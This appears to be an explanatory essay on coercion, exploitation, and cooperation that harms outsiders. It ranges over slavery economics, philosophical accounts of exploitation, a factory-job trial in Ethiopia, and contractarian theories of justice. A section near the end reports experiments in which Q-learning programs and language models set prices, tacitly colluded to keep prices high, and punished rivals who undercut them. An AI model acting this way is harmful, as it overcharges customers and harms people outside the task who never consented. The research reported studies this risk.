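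The fourth row shows that output can be a misleading guide to welfare. When people can choose their own work and home within the South, GDP falls from 6.5 percent above its level under slavery to 2.9 percent below it. Yet the freed people are better off, because many of them leave productive but miserable places for more pleasant ones.

Allen and colleagues call their estimate of the welfare gain a lower bound because it leaves out much of the violence and humiliation of slavery. But its size depends partly on how they interpret the fort payrolls. They infer from the 18 percent gap that people do only about 2.2 percent more work when their pay rises by 10 percent. If people are so reluctant to change how much they work, compensating them for being forced to do more takes a lot of money. Allen and colleagues report that the gain remains large for all reasonable estimates of how much people's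 work responds to pay.

#### Why the two studies disagree about output

Hornbeck and Logan describe a fall in output after emancipation, whereas Allen and colleagues calculate a rise, mainly because they make different assumptions about where freed people go. In Hornbeck and Logan's calculation, a freed person goes from producing 60 dollars a year on a slave farm to 40 on a free southern farm. In the final stage of Allen and colleagues' model, 69 percent of freed people move to the North, and the share who work in agriculture falls from 83 to 39 percent. They produce more in the North, so total output rises even though southern agriculture shrinks by 29 percent. When freed people have to stay in the South, output falls in this model too.

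Agricultural output in the slave states actually fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880. Freed people moved much less than the model predicts. Allen and colleagues suggest that family ties, racial violence and laws restricting Black workers may have kept them where they were. The 9.1 percent is therefore an estimate of what emancipation could have done if people had been able to move freely.

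The model partly supports Smith. Once masters can no longer use force, letting people keep their earnings raises output because they choose to work more. That incentive was missing under slavery, but on cotton plantations force raised output by more than the incentive would have.

### When employers choose force

Whether force is profitable depends on the work and on what other options the workers have. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) treat force as something an employer buys. He can offer better pay or spend money on "guns", their term for anything that makes refusing worse for the worker. In their model, force makes people work harder but always reduces the total welfare of employer and worker. This conclusion is stronger than Hornbeck and Logan's, which depends on how much masters extracted.

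Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that employers use less force on workers who have somewhere better to go. Employers use more force when they want more effort, but high effort is harder to get from a worker with good alternatives, so the employer settles for less effort and uses less force. A town that hires runaways can therefore help even the workers who stay on the estate.

A shortage of workers has less predictable effects. The economist Evsey Domar suggested that it encourages employers to use force, while some historians have argued that it helped to end feudalism by giving peasants better alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that both effects can occur. If the remaining workers produce less in total, the price of their output rises, which makes their effort more valuable to an employer who can force them to work. But other employers may compete to hire them, which improves their alternatives.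 Coercion increases only if the effect of the higher price outweighs the effect of these better alternatives.

Suppose an epidemic kills half the workers in a region. If the region grows most of the world's sugar and the survivors have nowhere else to go, sugar becomes expensive and planters have more reason to use force. If it grows a small part of the world's grain and nearby towns need workers, employers have less reason to use force, because the price of grain hardly changes and the survivors can leave. Having to buy guns before knowing whether they will find workers also discourages employers from using force, because the guns may go to waste.

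The model also suggests that force works better where workers don't need to invest in their relationship with a particular employer, for example by learning skills that are useful only to him. This is at least consistent with the fact that most American slaves worked in agriculture. James Henry Hammond, a leading South Carolina slaveholder, complained that a slave who became a mechanic was already "more than half-freed".

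Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that a market in slaves tends to make enslaved people worse off. Such a market can move people very efficiently to the masters who will get the most work out of them. In the decades before the Civil War, slaveholders moved many enslaved people from the older southern states to new cotton land further west, where their work was worth more. After emancipation, many freed people searched for the families they had lost.

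## Exploitation to which both sides agree

The weaker side often accepts a harsh bargain willingly, unlike enslaved people, who never agreed to work for their masters. Suppose a man who owns 100,000 pounds falls off his yacht far from land. The only captain nearby offers to throw him a rope for 95,000 pounds. The rescue would cost the captain 200 pounds in fuel and time. The man accepts, climbs aboard and later pays.

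The captain is 94,800 pounds richer and the man is alive. The deal is a Pareto improvement, and nobody pushed the man into the water. Yet many people would say that the captain wronged him.

*Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even in a deal that benefits both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that philosophers concentrate on such deals because harmful exploitation is less puzzling. For example, a trafficker's deception or threats, and the harm he does to his victims, already explain why he acts wrongly.

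### Exploitation without coercion or domination

A mugger leaves his victim worse off than if they had never met. The captain leaves the drowning man better off, so he seems to be making an offer rather than a threat. This is less clear if he has a duty to rescue the man anyway. In that case, when he says "pay or I'll leave", he is threatening to do something he has no right to do, and many philosophers would call that coercion.

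Exploitation doesn't seem to require coercion. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) adapts an example from the economist John Roemer. A and B each own land that gives them a decent living without any work. A's land would yield far more if someone worked on it, so A offers B a job. B accepts and becomes a little better off, while A does nothing and takes most of the crop. B could have refused and still had a decent living, but Roemer and Vrousalis both think that A exploits B. Coercion can also occur without exploitation. For example, a state forces people to pay taxes that support the sick and disabled, but the recipients don't exploit the taxpayers.

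Exploitation also differs from domination, which is the power to interfere in someone's life at will. A captain who throws the drowning man a rope for free has the same power over him as one who charges 95,000 pounds, but doesn't take advantage of it. The captain who does charge has no further power over the man once the money is paid.

We can say the captain harms the man only if we compare the outcome with a fair deal. If a fair price was 500 pounds, the man is 94,500 pounds worse off than he should have been, though far better off than if he had drowned.

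### What makes the advantage unfair

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes it hard to accept the simplest answer, that the captain takes too large a share of the gain. A stranger sells a bottle of water for 1,000 dollars to a hiker lost in the desert. If the hiker values survival at a million dollars, he gets 99.9 percent of the gain, so if taking most of the gain were exploitation, he would be exploiting the seller. To split the gain equally, he would have to pay about 500,000 dollars.

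The answer also depends on how we measure the gain. If we value the drowning man's life at the most he could pay, the surplus from the rescue is 99,800 pounds and the captain gets 95 percent of it. If we value his life at ten million pounds, the captain gets less than 1 percent.

#### A fair price

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different test in *Exploitation* (1996). He compared the actual price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. If ten captains were close enough to help, they would undercut one another until the price was not much more than 200 pounds. By this test, 95,000 pounds is clearly exploitative.

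John Locke had reached a similar view in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town near famine than in a well-supplied one, as long as the buyers could afford it. But if anchors usually sold for 100 pounds, it would be unjust to charge 5,000 for one because the buyer's ship was in distress.

A low-paid factory job can pass Wertheimer's test. If many factories compete for workers, but more people need work than there are jobs, the competitive wage may be very low. Wertheimer allowed that a price could be non-exploitative without being just, all things considered. An employer with no local competitors would fail the test if he used his position to pay less than a competitive wage.

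Kominers and Dworczak (2025), in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, judge market prices more strictly. They say price gouging occurs in a competitive market when lowering the price below the level that balances supply and demand would increase total welfare. Suppose poor families are buying corn from a rich merchant. A lower price would save them money that does them more good than it would have done him. But the corn may then run out before it reaches the families who need it most. If the first effect is larger, the merchant's price counts as gouging, even though Locke might have allowed it.

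#### Unequal ownership

Roemer looked at what people owned before they made the deal. In his account, one group exploits another if the exploited group would be better off leaving society with an equal share of society's property, and the exploiting group would be worse off leaving on the same terms. The exploiting group must also lose if the exploited group leaves with only what it has now, which shows that the exploiters benefit from the exploited group's presence.

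Roemer illustrates this with Robinson, who has a lot of capital, and Friday, who has little. Without trade, Robinson works eight hours a day to meet his needs and Friday works sixteen. If they trade finished goods, Robinson works four hours and Friday twelve. Both save four hours, but Roemer still thinks Robinson exploits Friday, because Friday would not have to do the extra work if he had an equal share of the capital.

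By this test, a factory owner exploits his workers if they are poor because property is unequally divided, even if he pays a competitive wage. Whether the captain exploits the man overboard depends on how the man came to need him. If the two men started with equal property and the man jumped overboard for a bet, there is no exploitation under Roemer's account.

Vrousalis thinks this answer is wrong. In his version of the rescue, a man is stuck in a pit and a passer-by will help only if the man pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis considers this exploitation even if the man had turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits.

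One reply is that leaving someone to drown is itself unjust, however he got into the water. Another is that people who take foolish risks can't expect others to bear the cost, since a guarantee of cheap rescue would encourage more risks. The second reply supports charging the reckless man more, but it hardly justifies charging him 95,000 pounds.

#### Power over another person

Vrousalis argues that A exploits B economically when A uses B's economic vulnerability to take some of what B's labour produces. He calls this a form of domination, but he uses the term more narrowly than Pettit does. On his account, A dominates B only if A takes advantage of its power over B in a way that disrespects B.

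On this view, the captain exploits the man no matter how the man fell in. A factory owner exploits his workers if he profits from their lack of property, whether or not the wage is competitive. Vrousalis argues that even if workers could take a job elsewhere, their employer may benefit from a power over them that employers have only as a group. He compares this to three thugs, none of whom could rob a man alone. One of them gets the man's money only because the other two are there to help, and then runs off with it.

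The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that people often profit from each other's needs without doing anything wrong, as when someone sells a hungry customer a sandwich at the normal price. Vrousalis (2016) replied that Arneson's own fairness-based account misses some real cases of exploitation and gives the concept no meaning beyond unfairness.

| Account | Test | The rescue | The low-paid factory job |
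|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer | Does the price differ from a fair competitive price? | Exploitative | Not exploitative if the wage is competitive |
| Roemer | Would the weaker side do better with an equal share of property? | Exploitative only if unequal ownership put the man at the captain's mercy | Exploitative if the workers' poverty comes from unequal ownership |
| Vrousalis | Does the stronger side enrich itself by using its power over the other? | Exploitative | Exploitative if the owner profits from the workers' lack of property |

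Ordinary usage combines parts of all three accounts. In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had roughly 550 philosophers and 1,500 members of the public rate how exploitative the trades were in short stories about people exchanging mugs, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("maximally"). Ratings rose when one side gained more or had a monopoly, and when both were true they rose by more than the sum of the two effects. They were especially high when the power came from an injustice, while bad luck made much less difference. Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026) reports that people on the left and right understand exploitation in very similar ways.

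The survey shows how people use the word "exploitation", which is some evidence against accounts that rely on a single factor. It can't settle whether exploitation is wrong when the victim benefits from it.

### The non-worseness claim

Wertheimer named an argument that such deals can't be seriously wrong, although he didn't accept it himself. According to the *non-worseness claim*, making a deal can't be morally worse than making no deal if certain conditions hold. The argument runs:

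1. The stronger party may permissibly refuse to deal at all.
2. The deal is better for both parties than no deal, both consent to it and it harms nobody else.
3. If refusing is permissible, an alternative that is better for both and harms nobody can't be morally worse.
4. So the deal can't be morally worse than no deal.

In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice*, Zwolinski (2009) uses this argument to defend price gouging. Suppose a storm cuts off a town's electricity. One woman drives there with generators that cost her 500 pounds each and sells them for 1,500 each. Her neighbour does nothing to help. People usually blame only the woman, although only she helped. Zwolinski concludes that her conduct is permissible, though not necessarily virtuous. He also argues that we should compare market prices with the realistic alternatives, and that the alternatives proposed by his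 critic Jeremy Snyder would be less just.

He has made a similar argument about sweatshops, which are factories with low pay, long hours and unsafe conditions. A firm that opens one in a poor country gives some people there a job they prefer to their other options. A firm that keeps its production at home does nothing for them, but few people condemn it.

#### Whether refusal is permissible

The first premise looks false in the rescue case. The captain can save a life for 200 pounds, and most people think he must. If leaving would be wrong, the argument can't excuse what he charges for staying.

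It is harder to show that a firm has a duty to open a factory in a particular country. But comparing help on bad terms with no help at all can also give us reason to criticise those who don't help. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests that exploitation may be as bad as we thought, and neglect worse than we thought. Someone who accepts the non-worseness claim could therefore still condemn the woman with the generators, as long as they condemned her neighbour at least as much.

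#### Whether the better deal must be permissible

Vrousalis challenges the third premise with a version of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Grasshopper sang all summer and needs shelter for the winter. Ant has three options: do nothing, offer shelter in return for a sweatshop contract, or offer it free. Ant would lose nothing by offering it free.

| What Ant does | Ant gets | Grasshopper gets |
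|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Offers shelter for a sweatshop contract | 12 | 2 |
| Offers free shelter | 10 | 3 |

Vrousalis thinks Ant probably has a duty to help. But he argues that even if Ant is free to do nothing, it must not choose the sweatshop contract if it decides to help. On this view, someone with no duty to help must still help fairly if he chooses to help.

The philosopher Joe Horton described a similar puzzle about rescue. Suppose you could save either one stranger or two, and either rescue would require the same great sacrifice from you. It is permissible to save nobody or to save both, but it seems wrong to save only one. As Edward points out in *Farewell to arms*, this seems to imply that you should save nobody rather than save one.

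The puzzle doesn't refute the third premise directly, because saving one stranger at a great sacrifice isn't better for you than doing nothing. But it casts doubt on the broader idea that helping someone can't be wrong when it would be permissible to help nobody. Ant's case also differs because the sweatshop contract gives Ant two more units than free shelter would, while leaving the second stranger to die gains you nothing. Horton thinks the two puzzles need different solutions, but Muñoz offers one solution to both in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*.

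Another objection comes from Landstrom, who argues that people who benefit from structural injustice have a duty not to impose "oppressive double binds" on its victims. These are choices that restrict the victims and help keep the injustice going. A firm that stayed away would not impose such a choice, so if Landstrom is right, dealing could be worse than not dealing.

These objections don't show that anyone should prevent the deal. Grasshopper would rather have 2 units than 1, so banning the contract would hurt Grasshopper if Ant then did nothing. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing because it does more good.

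Whether a ban helps the weaker party depends on how the stronger party would respond. If the law capped the price of a rescue at 500 pounds, the captain would still make 300 pounds by throwing the rope, so the cap would protect the drowning man. A factory in a highly competitive market may have no profit to give up, so some workers might lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose. Economists and philosophers disagree about how often this would happen.

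Even a convincing reply to the non-worseness claim may not settle the argument about low pay. Stanislas Richard points out that defenders of low pay also rely on Wertheimer's view that exploitation requires a defective market.

### A trial of factory jobs in Ethiopia

Defenders of sweatshops often support the second premise by pointing out that people queue for the jobs. In *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health*, the economists Blattman and Dercon tested whether such jobs leave people better off, working with five firms in Ethiopia. An early paper on the project reported that firms had many times more applicants than jobs and agreed to choose at random among qualified applicants (Blattman and Dercon 2012). Any later difference between those chosen and the rest was therefore unlikely to come from differences that existed before the jobs were offered.

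The sample consisted of 947 applicants, according to J-PAL's *Comparing the Impacts of Industrial Jobs and Self-Employment in Ethiopia*. Most were young women. The researchers assigned them to one of three groups:

- The first group received a job offer from one of the firms.
- The second received 300 dollars and business training to help them work for themselves.
- The third received neither, so that the researchers could compare the other two with it.

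The factory jobs offered more and steadier hours, but the pay was low and the conditions were risky. Most people who took a job left within months. After a year, those who had received a job offer were no more likely to be employed than the comparison group and earned no more. They also had more health problems, and serious ones had doubled, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Pros and cons of factory work, in new study from Ethiopia* (2016). The group that received money and training earned 33 percent more than the comparison group.

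Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2018), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, followed the same applicants for five years and found that the three groups had become almost identical. People who had received the grant gave up their small businesses and lost their extra earnings. The harm to health from factory work also appeared to be temporary.

These results don't show that the workers were foolish to accept the jobs. Blattman and Dercon found that applicants mostly took factory work to cope with a setback. A few months' wages at such a time may be worth a great deal, even if they make no difference to income a year later. An average can also hide large gains for some people and losses for others. But the health results cast doubt on the second premise, which requires every deal to be better for the worker than no deal. Some workers may have knowingly accepted the health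 risk, while others may have discovered it only after they started.

The trial has other limits. It compared people who received an offer with people who didn't, and some in the comparison group found factory work anyway. It also can't show what would happen to a country without factories, because factories may raise other people's wages or help the economy grow.

Still, we would expect the income result if employers with plenty of applicants pay little more than workers could earn elsewhere. Bruno left Angela just enough grain to make accepting no worse than refusing. Unlike enslaved people, the Ethiopian workers could at least leave when the job no longer suited them.

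### What agreement shows about welfare

When a worker accepts a job knowing what it involves, that is good evidence that she expects to be better off with it. This is a reason not to take the job away unless she will have something better. But she may be only slightly better off, and her life may still go badly. If she didn't know about the risks, she may not be better off at all.

Improving her alternatives would help her more reliably than forbidding the deal. A worker with savings or a basic income can refuse dangerous work or hold out for better pay. Although Vrousalis argues that an employer could still exploit her, as A exploited B in the example of the two plots of land, she would have much less to fear from refusing.

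The stronger side may have reason to prevent such improvements. A captain who makes his living from expensive rescues would lose money if a lighthouse were built, so he might pay the harbour authorities not to build one. Each man he rescued would still be better off accepting his price than refusing it.

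## Those who have nothing to offer, and outsiders who bear the cost

The captain throws his rope because the drowning man has 95,000 pounds. If the man had no money and no way of earning any, a captain who cared only about profit would sail on. Even an unfair bargain requires the weaker side to have something the stronger side wants and can't simply take. Some beings have nothing like that to offer, and others are harmed by deals in which they have no part.

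### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that justice, by which he meant mainly the rules of property and promising, exists only because it is useful. Nobody would need property if everything people wanted were as plentiful as air, or contracts if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves. The rules also lapse when people are desperate, so nobody blames a shipwreck survivor for seizing whatever will save his life. They are useful when goods are moderately scarce and people are partly selfish.

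Hume then added a condition about strength. He imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they would have no right to property. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and only our "compassion and kindness" would restrain us. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac calls this condition a rough equality of power.

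The condition follows from the rest of his theory. A and B respect each other's grain because each would suffer if the other stopped. A gains nothing by respecting the grain of a creature that can't retaliate.

Hume said that this was plainly our situation with animals. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position towards them, and that they had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". So they had also abandoned the gentleness that was supposed to remain when justice no longer applied. He also said that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery, but he thought that women could usually use their charm to gain a share in all the rights of society. But in England, a wife's wages legally belonged to her husband until 1870.

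### Gauthier's bargain and who is left out

Gauthier wanted to show that people who care only about their own goals would still accept moral limits. He compared two kinds of player in games like the harvest game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever gives him the highest payoff at the time. A *constrained maximiser* helps anyone he believes is like himself, even when he could gain by cheating, and refuses to help cheats. Players can judge each other's characters, but not perfectly.

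Suppose half the players are of each kind. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 percent of the time, and a cheat fools a constrained maximiser 20 percent of the time. If players get 1 whenever nobody helps, their averages are:

- constrained: 1 + (0.5 × 0.8 × 2) − (0.5 × 0.2 × 1) = 1.7
- straightforward: 1 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 4) = 1.4

With these payoffs and equal numbers of constrained maximisers and cheats, the constrained maximisers do better by being honest, even in a single meeting, if they recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as cheats fool them.

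The whole advantage comes from the 2 extra units that each player gains when both help. A pig can't help with the harvest in return for a promise, so an agent who shows it restraint gives something up and gets nothing back. Gauthier accepted this, writing that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He also conceded that when two parties are very unequal, the stronger may gain most by coercing the weaker, and that his theory then gives it no reason to refrain. His rule against profiting by making others worse off doesn't protect the pig either, because an agent has reason to accept that rule only towards those it hopes to cooperate with.

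The philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that this gets justice backwards. People usually think justice matters more when power is very unequal, but on this theory victims lose any claim to justice when they become too weak to enforce it. Gauthier could fairly answer that he was asking which moral beliefs a selfish person has reason to follow, not describing what most people believe. But then his argument shows only what self-interest gives us reason to do, not that the pig has no claim on us.

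Allen Buchanan argued in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) that whether someone can contribute depends partly on the framework other people have set up for cooperation. A man in a wheelchair can't work at a firm that is only reachable by stairs, but he may be its best worker once it installs a lift. In *The Limits of Reciprocity* (2012), Schmidtz quotes Buchanan's complaint that a theory of justice as reciprocity can't consider whether the choice of such a framework was just. Schmidtz keeps reciprocity at the core of a just society, but thinks any single principle is only one element of justice.

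A lift would not enable a pig to take part in business. But Buchanan's alternative, *subject-centred justice*, can include the pig, because it bases at least some rights on a being's needs or capacities, whether or not others can profit from that being.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argued that contract theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Even if only rational adults can negotiate, they could do so on behalf of others too. She also warned against defending disabled people only by pointing to their productivity, since some will never be productive. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* looks for a middle position, in which a duty to share fairly depends on some assurance that those who are *able* to reciprocate will.

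### Four attempts to bring them back in

Contractarians, who base morality on an agreement between self-interested people, have several replies. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that the agreement is hypothetical, so a small child's inability to consent isn't enough to exclude the child. This is correct, but we can imagine a pig's consent as easily as a baby's, and a self-interested person would still need a reason to offer the pig any terms.

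Another reply is that helpless people have relatives who can bargain for them. Suppose B's help is worth 10 units a year to A, and B will work only with people who contribute 2 units to the care of his disabled daughter. A will contribute, because B's help is worth more than that to him. This protects many people, because most of those who can't look after themselves have someone who loves them. But an orphan with the same disability gets nothing from A, and the daughter is safe only while A needs her father. Pet dogs have this kind of protection, but farm pigs usually don't, because the person with most power over them makes his living by selling them.

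A might also want insurance, because a stroke could disable him tomorrow. If one person in fifty will need 20 units of care, a contribution of 0.4 units from each person will cover it, and a cautious A will join. But A already knows that he wasn't born disabled, so he has no selfish reason to insure against that, except perhaps for his children's sake. He also has no selfish reason to join a scheme that protects pigs, because he can't become one.

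Rawls extended the insurance by imagining that people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance". In *Contractualism and Animals*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers explains that these people know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own qualities, such as how intelligent they are. They will protect the less able because each of them might turn out to be one. But they know they are rational agents, so they don't fear turning out to be animals.

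The veil of ignorance could also hide the parties' species. Carruthers rejects this because he thinks it would assume that animals have moral standing, which the theory is meant to decide. In lecture notes called *Contractualism on animals*, he argues that people trying to agree on rules, with no prior moral beliefs about animals, won't agree to give animals basic rights. He includes all humans because there is no sharp line between a very limited adult and a severely disabled one, so a rule that excluded some humans would be open to abuse, whereas the line between people and pigs is easy to see.

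The philosopher Norcross replies that all the well-known contract theories assume that animals lack basic moral standing instead of proving it. This seems right, at least against Rawls's version. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's intelligence from them but not their species, and that choice needs a defense. A selfish bargainer wouldn't agree to hide either, because an efficient agent that knows it is strong has no reason to negotiate as if it didn't know. The veil therefore protects people only from agents who already care about being fair.

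The last reply is that the weak may become strong. Suppose A loses 4 units by sparing B, and a mistreated B that later gained power would do A 50 units of harm. A will spare B if it thinks the chance of B gaining power is above 8 percent. But fear of B's future strength can also give A a reason to crush B now, as it did when A attacked in the first round because B was growing stronger. The pig has no chance of gaining power, so A has no such reason to spare it or to crush it.

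### When two parties gain and a third pays

Suppose A and B can gain 10 units between them from a joint project that leaves an outsider, C, 15 units worse off. C may be able to bargain and still get no say in the project. A and B are cooperating, but the three together are 5 units worse off.

If bargaining were free and the three could make binding contracts, Coase's reasoning suggests that the project would stop. C would pay up to 15 units to prevent it, and A and B would accept anything above 10. But if C pays 12, C is still 12 units worse off than if the others had left it alone, and A and B have learned that they can profit by planning harmful projects. If C could credibly threaten to do them more than 10 units of damage, they might stop without being paid. If C can neither pay nor retaliate, A and B will go ahead.

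C may also be a large group of people. If 15,000 people each lose a thousandth of a unit, few of them will find it worth their time to complain. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that large groups often fail to defend a common interest because each member benefits from the others' efforts whether or not she contributes. The people harmed may also not be born yet, in which case they can't organise at all.

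Patience, repeated dealings and quick detection of cheating help two parties keep their promises to each other, whether or not their cooperation harms anyone else. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the police want the prisoners to betray each other. If both stay silent, they get shorter sentences than if both confess, and their victims see less justice.

Price-fixing is the standard example of cooperation that harms outsiders. Suppose two shops can buy kettles for 20 pounds each, and together they can sell 100 − *p* kettles a week at a price of *p* pounds. If they compete hard, the price falls to about 20 pounds and they sell 80. If they agree to charge 60 pounds, they sell 40 and make a profit of 1,600 pounds. The 40 customers who still buy kettles pay 1,600 pounds more between them, and the 40 who now go without lose benefits worth 800 pounds in total. Customers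 therefore lose 2,400 pounds, which is 800 more than the shops gain.

Most countries ban such agreements. But sellers can sometimes keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects the others to punish a price cut. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, and it is hard to challenge under antitrust law.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing programs would learn tacit collusion without instructions. They used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is what all the sellers charged recently. After each round, it updates the score of the price it has just used:

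new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best score in the new situation).

Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the discount factor. Suppose the old score is 30, *α* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9. If the price brings a profit of 5 and leads to a situation whose best score is 40, the new score is 27 + 0.1 × (5 + 36), or 31.1. A price cut that earns a lot today but leads to low prices tomorrow therefore ends up with a poor score. The programs also sometimes try random prices to discover better ones.

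Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Collusion was weaker with more sellers but still substantial with three or four.

The punishments matter because high prices alone could be a mistake. In an earlier study, programs also kept output low, but they had no memory and gave no weight to the future, so they can't have been colluding in this sense. The main limitation was that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which is too long for most shops to wait.

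#### Language models

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, don't need this long period of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of them run competing firms for 300 rounds. They gave each model its costs, the last 100 rounds of prices, its sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round, and asked it in plain language to maximise long-run profit. They didn't tell it that its rival was a program, and the two models could communicate only through their prices.

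Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 21 times with each of two prompts, and it set prices above the competitive level under both. The first prompt stressed long-run profit and led to profits close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower with the second prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

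To test why prices stayed high, the researchers also went back to an early point in a run, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The model then charged substantially more. Telling the models that early profits were better than late ones made almost no difference to prices, although it should have made a purely rational seller more willing to undercut. GPT-4 said it would not help a user collude when asked directly, so a shopkeeper who used it to set prices could overcharge customers without meaning to.

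Later experiments show that the result depends heavily on who is competing. Keppo, Li and colleagues used an open-source model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), and told some sellers to care about long-run profit and others to care only about the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted language models | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
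| Two patient | 22% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Patience gives the sellers a reason to keep prices high, just as it gave A and B a reason to help with each other's harvests. But the customers would be better off if the sellers were short-sighted.

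*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs ended up charging little more than their costs. Language models that were given the full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high. But when the models were given only a summary and set a mixture of prices for the next 25 rounds, pairs of them moved towards competitive prices. In some mixed pairs, one model kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost.

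Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market between them. Language models did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products to supply.

These are small simulated markets without new competitors or regulators, so we can't use them to estimate how much real customers are overpaying. Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. The others undercut their rivals, got into more price wars and earned less, but were better for customers.

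### Generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders

Sellers can collude without disliking their customers, but loyalty within a group may have evolved together with hostility to outsiders. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed this in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), using a computer model of early human groups.

Each person in the model is either altruistic or selfish, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists make sacrifices to help their own group. Tolerant people gain by dealing peacefully with other groups, and parochial people give up these gains because they are hostile to outsiders. People who are both altruistic and parochial fight for their group. Groups with many parochial members get into more conflicts, and the group with more fighters tends to win and take over the loser's territory.

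Both traits put the person who has them at a disadvantage, so neither would be likely to last on its own. A simplified calculation shows how war can preserve them together. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 60 and 20 fighters respectively, and fighters leave 10 percent fewer descendants than everyone else. Without a war, the share of fighters in the two groups combined falls from 40 percent to 37.5 percent in a generation. But if the group with 60 fighters wins a war and its descendants fill both territories, the share rises to about 57 percent.

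Choi and Bowles found that their simulated populations tended towards one of two conditions. In one, most people were selfish and tolerant, and wars were rare. In the other, generous people often fought outsiders. The first condition gives some support to the optimistic argument, since selfish people who trade can keep the peace without any affection for each other. But the model gives no reason to expect people who cooperate closely to be kind to outsiders, and may give a reason to expect the opposite.

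The model shows only that this could have happened. It depends on wars between groups having been common and deadly, and anthropologists disagree about whether they were. In a 2013 study of 21 mobile foraging societies, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg found that most killings came from personal quarrels and other causes that had little to do with war.

### Whether moral concern widens

Hume was more hopeful about outsiders than about the weak. He thought the rules of justice begin within a family, spread when families join into a society, and spread again when societies find it useful to deal with each other. Robert Wright argued similarly in *Nonzero* (2000) that as technology and trade spread, more people can gain from each other's success and so have more reason to tolerate and understand each other. He half-joked that one reason not to bomb Japan was that the Japanese had built his minivan.

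A merchant who depends on foreign customers has a reason to learn their language and to object when his government mistreats them. But depending on others isn't enough to protect them. British households in the eighteenth century depended on sugar grown by slaves, which was a reason to keep the slaves working, and people who eat pork depend on pigs. The restraint comes from the other side's ability to withhold something, and slaves had little of that ability and pigs have none.

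Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) also starts with family and mutual help, but argues that reasoning extends concern further. When people have to justify what they do to others in their group, "because it's good for me" won't persuade anyone, so they look for reasons that everyone can accept. Once used to this, they may struggle to explain why the suffering of a foreigner, or a pig, should count for less. Singer's argument could extend concern to beings with no power at all, but it works only on agents who are willing to change their goals in response to it, and an agent might reason well about how to achieve a goal without ever asking whether it should pursue it.

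Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that concern has already spread to beings who can neither reward nor punish the people who help them, and that self-interest can't explain this (*Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, presented by Buchanan in 2015 and later developed in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, 2018). In 1822, for example, the British Parliament banned cruelty to cattle. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it almost 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, mostly for the benefit of people who could give British voters nothing in return.

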